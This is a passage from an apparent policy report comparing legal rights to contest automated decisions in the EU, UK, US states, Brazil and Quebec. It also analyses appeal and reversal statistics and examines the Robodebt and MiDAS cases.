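Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, they would end Article 22's status as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's later article *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states dropped this change from a first compromise draft. The Council, which represents those states, agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, explains that negotiations can't start until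 the European Parliament also has a position. Parliament still had none four days later, when Rijo (2026) described the Council's text in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The existing Article 22 stands until the Council and Parliament agree.

### The AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even when a human made the final decision. As Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* sets out, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the affected person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main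 elements of the decision. Article 86 sets no deadline and gives no right to a review, so someone who learns that the decision was wrong must use another law to change it.

It is unclear when this right, set out in Article 86 of the AI Act, begins. Most of the Act was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems until December 2, 2027, but only those in the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the general start date hasn't changed for provisions without their own date, which suggests that people have been able to use Article 86 since August 2026.

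A company could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, because the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed part. One counterargument is that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, but a court or regulator would need to settle the question.

Even on the earlier date, few people will know to ask. Organisations must tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, but this duty is in the postponed part of the regulation, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records a grace period for it. The regulation also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before Chapter III applies, unless their design later changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2, 2030. A private lender with an old model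 could therefore argue that it never has to give an Article 86 explanation, although it would still have to obey the GDPR.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's most complete procedure is for disputes with online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated tools. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free. The platform can use software to help decide the complaint, but it can't rely on software alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. If the complaint is justified, the platform must reverse its original decision without undue delay.

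The user can also take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 if the case is very complex. If the platform loses, it pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable costs. A user who loses doesn't have to repay the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. For years, Congress has debated a similar penalty for baseless bid protests.

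A platform must engage with the outside body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision. GAO's decisions aren't binding either, but a platform doesn't depend on a legislature for its budget as an agency does.

Someone who reports a post can use both channels if the platform leaves it up. The author benefits when a platform wrongly permits a post, but another person has a reason to complain and a right to be heard, as in government contracting. None of the other laws in this section gives outsiders a comparable role.

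### The United Kingdom

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but loosened it in February 2026, when the automated-decision provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. They replace the general ban on automating significant decisions with permission to do so on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

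In exchange, the organisation must tell people about significant decisions it made without meaningful human involvement, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. As in the EU, the review's weaknesses are that the organisation conducts it and the decision stays in force. After the review, the person can go to the data protection regulator or to court.

Britain and the EU may also draw the line between automated and human decisions differently. British ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, and British courts may consider the *SCHUFA* ruling but don't have to follow it. A lender whose staff routinely approve an outside agency's score could therefore have to offer applicants a review in Berlin but not in London.

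### Decisions by US government bodies

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process applies when government takes away something a person is legally entitled to, whether a clerk or a computer made the decision. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that the Supreme Court requires notice that tells people what is happening and gives them an opportunity to object. A test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) determines how much of a hearing they get. Courts weigh what the person could lose against the burden on the government, and consider how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision and how much additional safeguards would help. The Supreme Court had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments that people needed to live on in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), but in *Mathews* it allowed officials to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing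 later.

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, has some of the strongest protections. A state must usually give 10 days' notice before it reduces someone's care. If the person asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect, their care generally continues until the ruling. They can examine their case file, and the hearing is run by an official who had no part in the original decision. The state normally has 90 days to rule, and it must restore any care that it wrongly cut.

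If a patient loses an appeal, the state can try to recover the cost of the care it provided while the appeal was pending. An incumbent contractor that protests keeps what it earns during the stay, except under a new, narrow defence rule. The US is therefore more lenient toward a large company that causes delay than toward a patient who does.

These rights are harder to use when software makes the assessment. The Lawfare article draws on a workshop whose participants included a severely disabled woman. She had struggled to challenge Idaho's Medicaid agency after it automated its assessments of need. The workshop recommended that software never replace the legal test for a benefit. If the law entitles patients to medically necessary care, they should be able to prove necessity with facts that the software ignored. The workshop also recommended that agencies stop contractors from using trade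 secrecy to block challenges, and that they avoid AI techniques that make decisions impossible to contest.

The White House budget office sets separate rules for federal agencies. Its memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. By April 2026, agencies had to offer people affected by such decisions timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The memorandum doesn't define "timely" or require an independent reviewer, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirement. It also dropped its 2024 predecessor's requirement to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision. People who never learn that AI was involved are unlikely to ask for a review. They also can't normally enforce an internal instruction like this in court.

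### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders had to explain refusals long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to identify the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute mistakes. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or can't verify.

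Neither law lets applicants contest the refusal itself or requires the lender to reconsider it. An applicant can prove that someone else's debt was on their file and have the agency remove it, but they still have to apply again from the beginning. They can sue if the lender discriminated or didn't give proper notice, but a lender that gave an honest reason based on bad data may have broken neither rule.

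### California and Colorado

California's rules on automated decisions apply to important decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare when technology replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. Businesses already using such technology must comply from January 1, 2027. A business must notify people before using the technology on them and, if they ask, explain its logic and how it affected the outcome. It must also let them opt out, unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer (DLA Piper, 2026). The reviewer needs authority to change the decision but can work for the business.

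Colorado offers a human review but no opt-out. Its 2024 law, the first comprehensive state law on AI, would have required companies to assess and manage the risks of their systems. Industry and the federal government opposed it. According to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), the president criticised the law by name in a December 2025 order that also set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws. Elon Musk's company x.AI also sued. On May 14, 2026, before the 2024 law had taken effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement.

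Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the law that replaced Colorado's AI Act applies when software "materially influences" a decision about, for example, a job, insurance or public benefits. A tool that ranks job applicants can qualify even if a manager makes the final choice, so the law avoids the problem that the EU court faced in *SCHUFA*. It covers both refusals and worse terms, such as a much higher price.

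Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the company must explain the decision and the software's part in it. The person can ask for correction of wrong data and for a human review. The reviewer must have training and the power to overturn the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and can't simply defer to the software. These standards for the reviewer are stricter than those in Article 22.

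But a company has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a person who is refused one can't sue under this law because only the state attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The law also doesn't require a company to correct a score or prediction, as opposed to the data behind it. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine warned that x.AI's lawsuit could delay it. The court has barred the attorney general from acting on any violation, including of the replacement law, that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on x.AI's request for an injunction.

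### Brazil and Quebec

Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of any decision that affects their interests and relies solely on automated processing. The 2018 text required a human to do the review, but later changes removed that requirement, and in 2019 the president vetoed an attempt to restore it. A company may therefore use one program to review another's decision. If the company cites trade secrecy and refuses to explain its criteria, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. Most of the other laws lack this link between one person's request and an inspection of the whole system.

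Since September 2023, Quebec's private-sector privacy law has given people a right to contest fully automated decisions, whether or not the decisions are significant. A company must disclose that a decision was fully automated by the time it announces the decision. On request, it must also identify the personal information it used and the main factors behind the result. The person can then put their case to an employee who can review the decision. As with Article 22, a company can avoid the rule by giving a human a real part in the decision.

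### Compared with a bid protest

Most of these laws provide notice and some kind of reason, which a losing bidder also gets before it protests. Their review procedures are much weaker. Usually the organisation reviews itself, the decision remains in force during the review, and nobody publishes the result, so later applicants can't use it. Medicaid hearings come closest to GAO's procedure, and states must give the public access to the rulings, with confidential details protected. The table covers the first formal review under each law, plus the outside dispute body under the Digital Services Act. Regulators and courts may offer more protection later, and their rulings are often public.

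| | Notice | Reasons | Access to the record | Independent reviewer | Decision suspended | Deadline for review | Remedy | Published rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid protest at GAO | Yes | Yes | Yes, through lawyers | Yes | Yes, unless overridden | 100 days | Recommendation, nearly always followed | Yes |
| EU: GDPR | Yes | On request | Own data and the logic used | No | No | 1 month, up to 3 | Human reconsideration | No |
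| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | From December 2027 | On request | No | No review | No | None | Explanation only | No |
| EU: Digital Services Act | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, at the outside body | No | 90 days, up to 180 | Non-binding decision | Not required |
| UK | Yes | On request | Own data and the logic used | No | No | 1 month, up to 3 | Human reconsideration | No |
| US: Medicaid cuts | Yes, in advance | Yes | Yes | Official with no part in the decision | Yes, if requested in time | Usually 90 days | Care restored | Yes |
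| US: credit refusals | Yes | Yes | Credit report | No review of the refusal | No | 30 days for report errors | Corrected report | No |
| US: M-25-21 | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | No | "Timely" | Left to the agency | No |
| California | Before use | On request | The logic used and its effect | No | No | 45 days for an explanation, up to 90 | Opt-out or human appeal | No |
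| Colorado, from 2027 | Yes | Yes | Own data | No | No | None fixed | Corrected data, human reconsideration | No |
| Brazil | On request | On request | Criteria, subject to trade secrecy | No, and need not be human | No | None fixed | Reconsideration | No |
| Quebec | Yes | On request | Own data and main factors | No | No | None fixed | Chance to be heard by a human | No |

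## How often do people contest these decisions, and how often do they win?

There are large public counts of challenges to three kinds of decision: refusals by US health insurers, moderation by online platforms, and account bans by AI companies. In each case, most of the people affected never contest the decision.

The table uses the newest figures that cover both decisions and challenges. The insurance figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research group. The TikTok row combines data from *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post that tabulates the platforms' official EU reports, with counts of moderation actions from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). The last row is from Anthropic's *System Trust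 and Reporting* (2026). Some percentages are calculated from these sources.

| Decisions | Number | Contest rate | Reversal rate | Share of all decisions reversed | Made by AI, a fixed rule or a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 81% | 9% | Not separated |
| Refusals in traditional Medicare, 2022 | 72,000 | 6.4% | 29% | 2% | Not separated |
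| TikTok moderation in the EU, second half of 2025 | 169 to 259 million | 6% to 9% | 46% | 3% to 4% | About 91% fully automated |
| Account bans by Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 11.4 million | 3.5% | 11% | 0.4% | Not separated |

All of these contest rates are higher than GAO's upper estimate of 1.5% for defence procurements, though many of those purchases are too small to be worth a protest.

### Health insurance

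Medicare is the US public insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. About half of its members get cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. Nearly all of these members need their insurer's advance approval, called prior authorisation, for expensive care such as chemotherapy or a hospital stay.

In 2024, patients and their doctors appealed about 470,000 of the 4.1 million refusals and won about 380,000 of those appeals, or 81%. More than 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged, and we can't assume that 81% of those were wrong too. As KFF points out, an insurer may reverse a reasonable refusal because the doctor later supplied a document missing from the first request. But if a tenth of the unchallenged refusals were wrong, that would be about 360,000 mistakes, nearly as many as the refusals reversed on appeal.

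Appeal and reversal rates vary widely between insurers. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6% of refusals, compared with 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser reversed 51% of appealed refusals, and Centene reversed 95.5%. In traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly, patients and suppliers appealed 19.6% of refusals for ambulance transport in 2022 and won 26% of the time. For certain medical equipment, they appealed 1.5% of refusals and won 64% of the time. Perhaps people appealed equipment refusals only when they had a strong case.

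KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The Medicare Advantage figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, so it doesn't necessarily show a drop from the earlier 81%. Insurers don't have to publish how many appeals these percentages are based on, so the 2025 figures don't show how often people contest refusals.

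Neither set of figures separates refusals by AI from refusals by staff. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approved or refused using technology such as AI.

### Lawsuits over algorithms

Medicare Advantage members file 93% of Medicare appeals over coverage in skilled nursing facilities, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AI is coming to Medicare claims*. A 2024 Senate investigation found that the insurer Humana refused requests for care after a hospital stay at more than 16 times its overall refusal rate, according to a summary by the software vendor Kaizen Automation. This happened while insurers were introducing AI review tools. The timing suggests that the tools may have caused the refusals, but doesn't prove it.

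In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a case brought in Minnesota in November 2023, the families of two Medicare Advantage members who had died accused the insurer of cutting off nursing care based on the output of a program called nH Predict. The program estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that more than 90% of appeals succeeded, which they took to mean that the program was wrong more than 90% of the time. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract continue, and excused the families from first completing Medicare's appeals process.

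If both of the families' figures are right, successful appeals account for about 0.18% of refusals. The appeals alone can't show whether the program was also wrong in most of the other cases, or whether it was fairly accurate and the roughly two patients in a thousand who won were the clearest victims of its errors.

A 2023 California lawsuit against Cigna, another insurer, concerns software that applied a fixed rule rather than making a prediction. The software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna would cover for that diagnosis. The plaintiffs allege that company doctors then signed refusals in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. If so, the rule in effect made those decisions, but a count based on signatures would attribute them to doctors.

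### Medicare's trial of AI review

In January 2026, the government began testing AI review in traditional Medicare. The trial, called WISeR, operates in six states and requires prior authorisation for selected services, including nerve stimulator implants and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. AI helps review the requests, but Kaizen Automation notes that a licensed clinician must make every refusal.

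The early results are mostly about delay. BHM's *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization* summarises an April 2026 news report on data hospitals gave to Congress, which showed patients waiting longer for care. No appeal or reversal rate seems to be public. In June, lawmakers asked the agency that runs Medicare for the trial's refusal and appeal rates in each state, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026).

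A low appeal rate wouldn't mean that patients had accepted the refusals. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a doctor whose request is refused can appeal only after providing the treatment and submitting a claim for it, and so risks not being paid. If the doctor won't take that risk, the patient goes without the treatment and no appeal is filed. DLA Piper also says that Medicare once paid auditors contingency fees, which led to refusals and a large backlog of appeals, and warns that this could happen again if WISeR creates similar incentives.

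### Online platforms

In the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they published an outcome. The rate was 10% at YouTube, 46% at TikTok and 94% at the online shop SHEIN. Sellers may win more often because a document can often settle a dispute over a product, while deciding whether a joke is harassment takes judgement. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but published no outcomes.

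In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them through automated systems without human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). "Automated" can cover both AI and fixed rules, such as removing any image that matches a banned list.

For other platforms, it is hard to tell whether a person or an automated system made the decision. Trujillo and colleagues compared the platforms' summary reports with an EU database in which platforms must record each decision. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summaries but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked practically all of its decisions as manual, although it supposedly made them on the day the content appeared. TikTok reported 259 million actions in its summary but 169 million in the database, which is why the table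 gives ranges.

Reversals can still help check a platform's claims about its accuracy. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, argues that the total number of mistakes can't be estimated from appeal results because the people who appeal are too unrepresentative. But when a platform reverses a removal on the same evidence and under the same rules, it admits a mistake. The number of such reversals is therefore a minimum for the number of wrong removals, whoever chose to appeal.

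TikTok told the EU that its automated moderation had a precision of 97.6%, meaning that 2.4% of the items it acted against were mistakes. TikTok also reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, which is 2.8% or 4.2% of its actions, depending on which of two counts of total actions is used. Either way, it reversed more decisions than a 2.4% error rate seems to allow.

The 97.6% could still be true, because some of the complaints may have concerned earlier decisions, decisions by staff, or posts that TikTok had left up, and some users may have supplied new information. Agarwal and colleagues recommend checking for mismatches like these before blaming the moderation. A regulator with access to TikTok's records could check.

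### Outside reviewers

Users rarely take disputes outside the platforms. In the second half of 2025, they took 14,989 disputes to the Act's outside dispute bodies, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided. Those bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the cases they finished, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*.

That percentage makes the platforms' decisions look worse than the evidence warrants, because many of the rulings were probably made by default. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest such bodies, separates default rulings from reviewed cases in its *Transparency Report* (2026). Between April 2025 and March 2026, it decided 7,378 cases for the user by default because the platform hadn't sent the disputed content. In the 2,907 cases where reviewers could examine the content, they overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time. The rate was 63%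 when the user wanted someone else's post removed and 52% when the user wanted their own restored. The report doesn't give the number of original decisions that were automated.

Defaults, which are non-binding rulings in the user's favour made without seeing the evidence, are most common when a platform has suspended someone's account. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspensions but could review the content in fewer than 150, and it overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed. Most of the other users can expect a default.

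Meta's Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews the company's moderation, works on a much smaller scale. It chooses a few cases from a very large pool of appeals, usually because they raise a difficult or important question. Its reversal rate is therefore a poor guide to Meta's ordinary decisions, whether made by software or staff. The board also recommends policy changes. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. In the second half of that year, the board took up Meta's approach to disabling accounts for the first time.

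### Accounts banned by AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes counts of bans and appeals every six months. The figures below come from its 2026 page, an archived report for late 2025, and two earlier editions, *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025). The percentages are calculated from the rounded counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Contest rate | Reversal rate |
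|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Bans and appeals both rose about eightfold in early 2026, but successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reinstate them. The counts fit either explanation. They also cover accounts rather than people, so one spammer with 1,000 accounts could add 1,000 bans and no appeals.

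Anthropic uses automated detection but doesn't say how many of these bans came from AI, fixed rules or staff. Its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists reasons ranging from repeated violations of its usage policy, which can require judgement, to opening an account from an unsupported country, which a simple rule can detect. An appeal against a location ban probably depends on one fact, while an appeal over misuse may require someone to interpret a conversation, so we can't learn much about either from a single reversal rate for both.

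OpenAI publishes less. Its *Trust & transparency* page counts government requests and child safety reports but not bans, appeals or reinstatements. OpenAI also files separate data on EU complaints, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts some warnings as suspensions. Dividing complaints by suspensions would therefore understate how often suspended users complain. OpenAI uses both automated systems and human review in enforcement.

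Appeal counts can also miss corrections that a company makes in bulk. On July 5, 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended many accounts at once, and it later reported the problem as resolved. In the forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a support representative told a user banned on July 4 that the ban wasn't part of that event and that a specialist team had reviewed it individually.

### Why people don't appeal

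Some people don't appeal because they know the decision was right, or because a deleted comment isn't worth the time. Others have a good case but don't know they can appeal. *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers in the U.S.*, a 2024 survey report by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, found that fewer than half of the people who noticed a billing error challenged it. The most common reason people gave for not challenging an error was not knowing they had the right. Appeals Centre Europe has complained that platforms make only weak efforts to tell users about outside review, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025).

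Others don't appeal because they expect to lose. In a 2023 American Medical Association survey, this was the most common reason doctors gave for not appealing an insurer's refusal. Doctors also said that the patient couldn't wait or that they lacked the staff. Their pessimism is surprising, since four in five Medicare Advantage appeals succeed. Doctors who appeal only strong cases may be right to expect less from the rest, but many are probably giving up on cases they would win.

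The doctor's office also does much of the work of appealing, while the patient gets most of the benefit. If an appeal takes $100 of staff time and has an 81% chance of success, it is worthwhile for any treatment worth more than about $125 to the patient, but the office may still decide it can't spare the $100.

An appeal procedure doesn't necessarily make people feel they have been treated fairly. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios ran an online experiment on ways to appeal social media moderation decisions. None of the designs made participants see the decision as fairer or feel more in control than having no appeal did. Participants used their appeals to dispute the decision, but also to object to automation and inconsistent enforcement, and a reviewer who can only restore one post can't resolve those broader objections.

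Poor procedures also discourage people from appealing. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's preliminary finding that Meta's procedure for challenging moderation decisions breaks the Digital Services Act. The Commission objected that Facebook and Instagram didn't seem to let users explain their appeals or attach evidence.

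Platforms can also stop handling complaints from people who repeatedly file baseless ones. They imposed about 1.65 million of these suspensions in the second half of 2025, and YouTube accounted for 1.5 million of them. That may be because YouTube attracts more spam, but a user with a genuine grievance could also hesitate to complain again after losing once.

### Unequal use

People with less money and education tend to have less time for paperwork and less experience of official procedures. In the Commonwealth Fund's survey, younger people and those on low incomes were especially likely to say they hadn't challenged a bill because they didn't know they had the right to. KFF reports that a quarter of insured adults have trouble understanding some of the terms their insurer uses. Illness also makes appealing harder, and people who need weeks of nursing care are in a poor position to argue with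 the company that pays for it.

The evidence on whether language is also a barrier is mixed. Appeals Centre Europe accepts forms in only seven languages, which don't include Lithuanian or Slovak. Yet Lithuania and Slovakia are among the five countries that send it the most eligible disputes per person. One active organisation could account for much of a small country's total.

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that individual rights over automated decisions place too much of the burden on people who mostly lack the time, money and expertise to use them. People who report illegal content to a platform face a similar burden, because they often have to say, without legal training, which kind of law it breaks.

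Appeals can create unfairness when one group uses them more than another. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 500 rich applicants and 500 poor ones. If 40% of the rich applicants and 10% of the poor ones contest, and reviewers reverse 80% of the contested refusals, 340 rich applicants and 460 poor ones remain wrongly refused. Without appeals, this gap would close but 200 more people would be wrongly refused, so the example is a better argument for helping poor applicants contest than for abolishing appeals.

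### Representation, collective complaints and automatic review

One way to help is to let someone else contest the decision. Doctors already appeal for their patients, and EU law lets users ask a non-profit organisation to act for them. Both individuals and organisations bring cases to Appeals Centre Europe, which credits user groups with making March 2026 its busiest month. AI tools that draft appeals could make both kinds of help cheaper.

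But representatives have their own interests. A doctor who depends on an insurer may not want to challenge it. This could be one reason appeals are so rare at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals and contracts with an affiliated medical group. Kaiser's doctors may also make fewer requests that it would refuse, or agree with more of its refusals. Campaign groups tend to concentrate on the problems they campaign about, so someone with an unusual grievance may find no group to take it up.

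A collective complaint can help people who never appealed. In the *Lokken* case, the families want to represent other UnitedHealth patients as well as their own relatives, and one ruling could cover all of them. But lawsuits are slow. More than a year passed before the judge decided which claims could continue, while a patient in a nursing facility needs an answer within days. The patient's family may eventually receive compensation, but too late for the patient to get the missed care.

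Automatic review requires the least effort from the person affected. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without further action by the patient. The other two types of insurance in the 2025 figures have no automatic outside review, and their insurers reverse fewer refusals. Federal health inspectors have suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers may review first appeals more carefully because they know an outsider will check any they reject. The difference could also come from the patients or treatments involved, since older people on Medicare need different care from most people with marketplace insurance.

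But this safeguard starts only after someone appeals, so it does nothing for the 88.5% of refusals that nobody contests. Reviewing all of those would have added more than 3.6 million cases in 2024, nearly eight times the number of appeals. An insurer or regulator could instead start with the kinds of refusal that people rarely contest but usually get reversed when they do. In traditional Medicare, refusals for medical equipment would be a sensible place to start.

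## When do individual challenges expose a fault in the whole system?

In March 2017, an Australian tribunal member deciding one person's appeal ruled that the government had no lawful basis for a whole class of welfare debts. The government kept raising such debts for more than two years.

### Robodebt

The debts came from Robodebt, the popular name for a scheme to recover overpaid benefits. It began as a pilot in 2015 and moved online in September 2016. A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office recorded only what an employer had paid over a whole year or period of employment. The scheme divided that total equally among the fortnights.

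Suppose a student earns A$13,000 over 13 fortnights of full-time work, then studies for the other 13, claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income. Averaging spreads the money over all 26 fortnights, so the student seems to have earned A$500 in each fortnight on benefits. If the benefit shrinks once income passes A$300 a fortnight, the computer wrongly calculates an overpayment for each of those 13 fortnights. In an article for Austaxpolicy, an expert who reported to the public inquiry into Robodebt points out that averaging is particularly inaccurate for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

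Before Robodebt, staff had checked the most suspicious mismatches by hand, about 20,000 a year, and could ask employers for details. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the new process covered about 867,000 possible overpayments from three tax years. Under it, people had to explain the mismatches themselves, sometimes for wages earned five years earlier. If they didn't reply, or their reply didn't satisfy the department, the department assumed they owed a debt and added a 10% "recovery fee". The department's lawyers had advised in December 2014 that averaging income was inconsistent with the law.

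People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many won. Kyrou (2024) recounts in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted it in about 114. The department lost the argument about 79% of the time, although some of those rulings came after the scheme had ended. According to the inquiry, as reported by the Canberra Times, the tribunal hadn't considered the legal provisions that might make averaging unlawful in the 114 decisions that accepted it.

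The tribunal member who made the March 2017 ruling, a law professor named Terry Carney, did consider them. He had ordered the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply skipped two of the questions. Carney held that averaging could not prove a debt, and he ruled the same way four more times that year.

These rulings had little effect beyond the people who had appealed, because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at this first level. An appeal by the department would have taken the case to a second level, where the tribunal usually published its decisions, but the department never appealed. In May 2018, an internal recommendation warned that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department accepted each loss, didn't mention the rulings in later cases, and kept averaging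 on the grounds that not every tribunal member had rejected it.

Even inside the department, nobody seems to have been keeping track of the rulings. The New Daily (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read the key ruling. She told the inquiry that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person. The staff presumably had other work, but one clerk recording why the department lost each case would have found the pattern. The head of the department, who had a legal duty to consider relevant rulings, never heard about them.

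Publicity had more effect. Carney left the tribunal in September 2017 and criticised averaging in a journal article the next year. The inquiry found that this article and another tribunal decision led officials to ask a law firm for advice. In August 2018 the firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. The officials never had the draft finalised and didn't act on it.

A court case stopped the scheme. Amato, a recipient, sued in the Federal Court, and BTW Media reports that the case ended in consent orders in 2019. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, says the department announced in November 2019 that it would stop relying solely on averaging. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The tribunal had made about one ruling on averaging for every 700 people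 repaid.

The inquiry, a Royal Commission, concluded in July 2023 that the department could continue an unlawful scheme because the rulings were unpublished and the department kept them from applicants and from the tribunal in other cases. It also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated Robodebt in 2017, and had concealed the 2014 legal advice. The Ombudsman therefore missed the fault, despite being an outside investigator with broad powers.

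### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the fraud findings examined in a partial check were wrong. In 2017, the agency finished a larger review of cases from October 2013 to August 2015, including 62,784 in which the accused person had never appealed. The table uses figures from the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017); the last column and the totals are calculated from them.

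| Who made the fraud finding | Cases not appealed | Share reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

People rarely check decisions that nobody contested, and here most of them were wrong. Another 4,955 cases had gone through appeals. Even if every appeal succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about a tenth of the false findings. The lower rate in the second row suggests that investigators helped, although the program may have sent them different kinds of cases.

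A reversal didn't always mean the person owed nothing. The agency said most of these people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to cheat. The error still harmed them, because a fraud finding carried a penalty on top of repayment.

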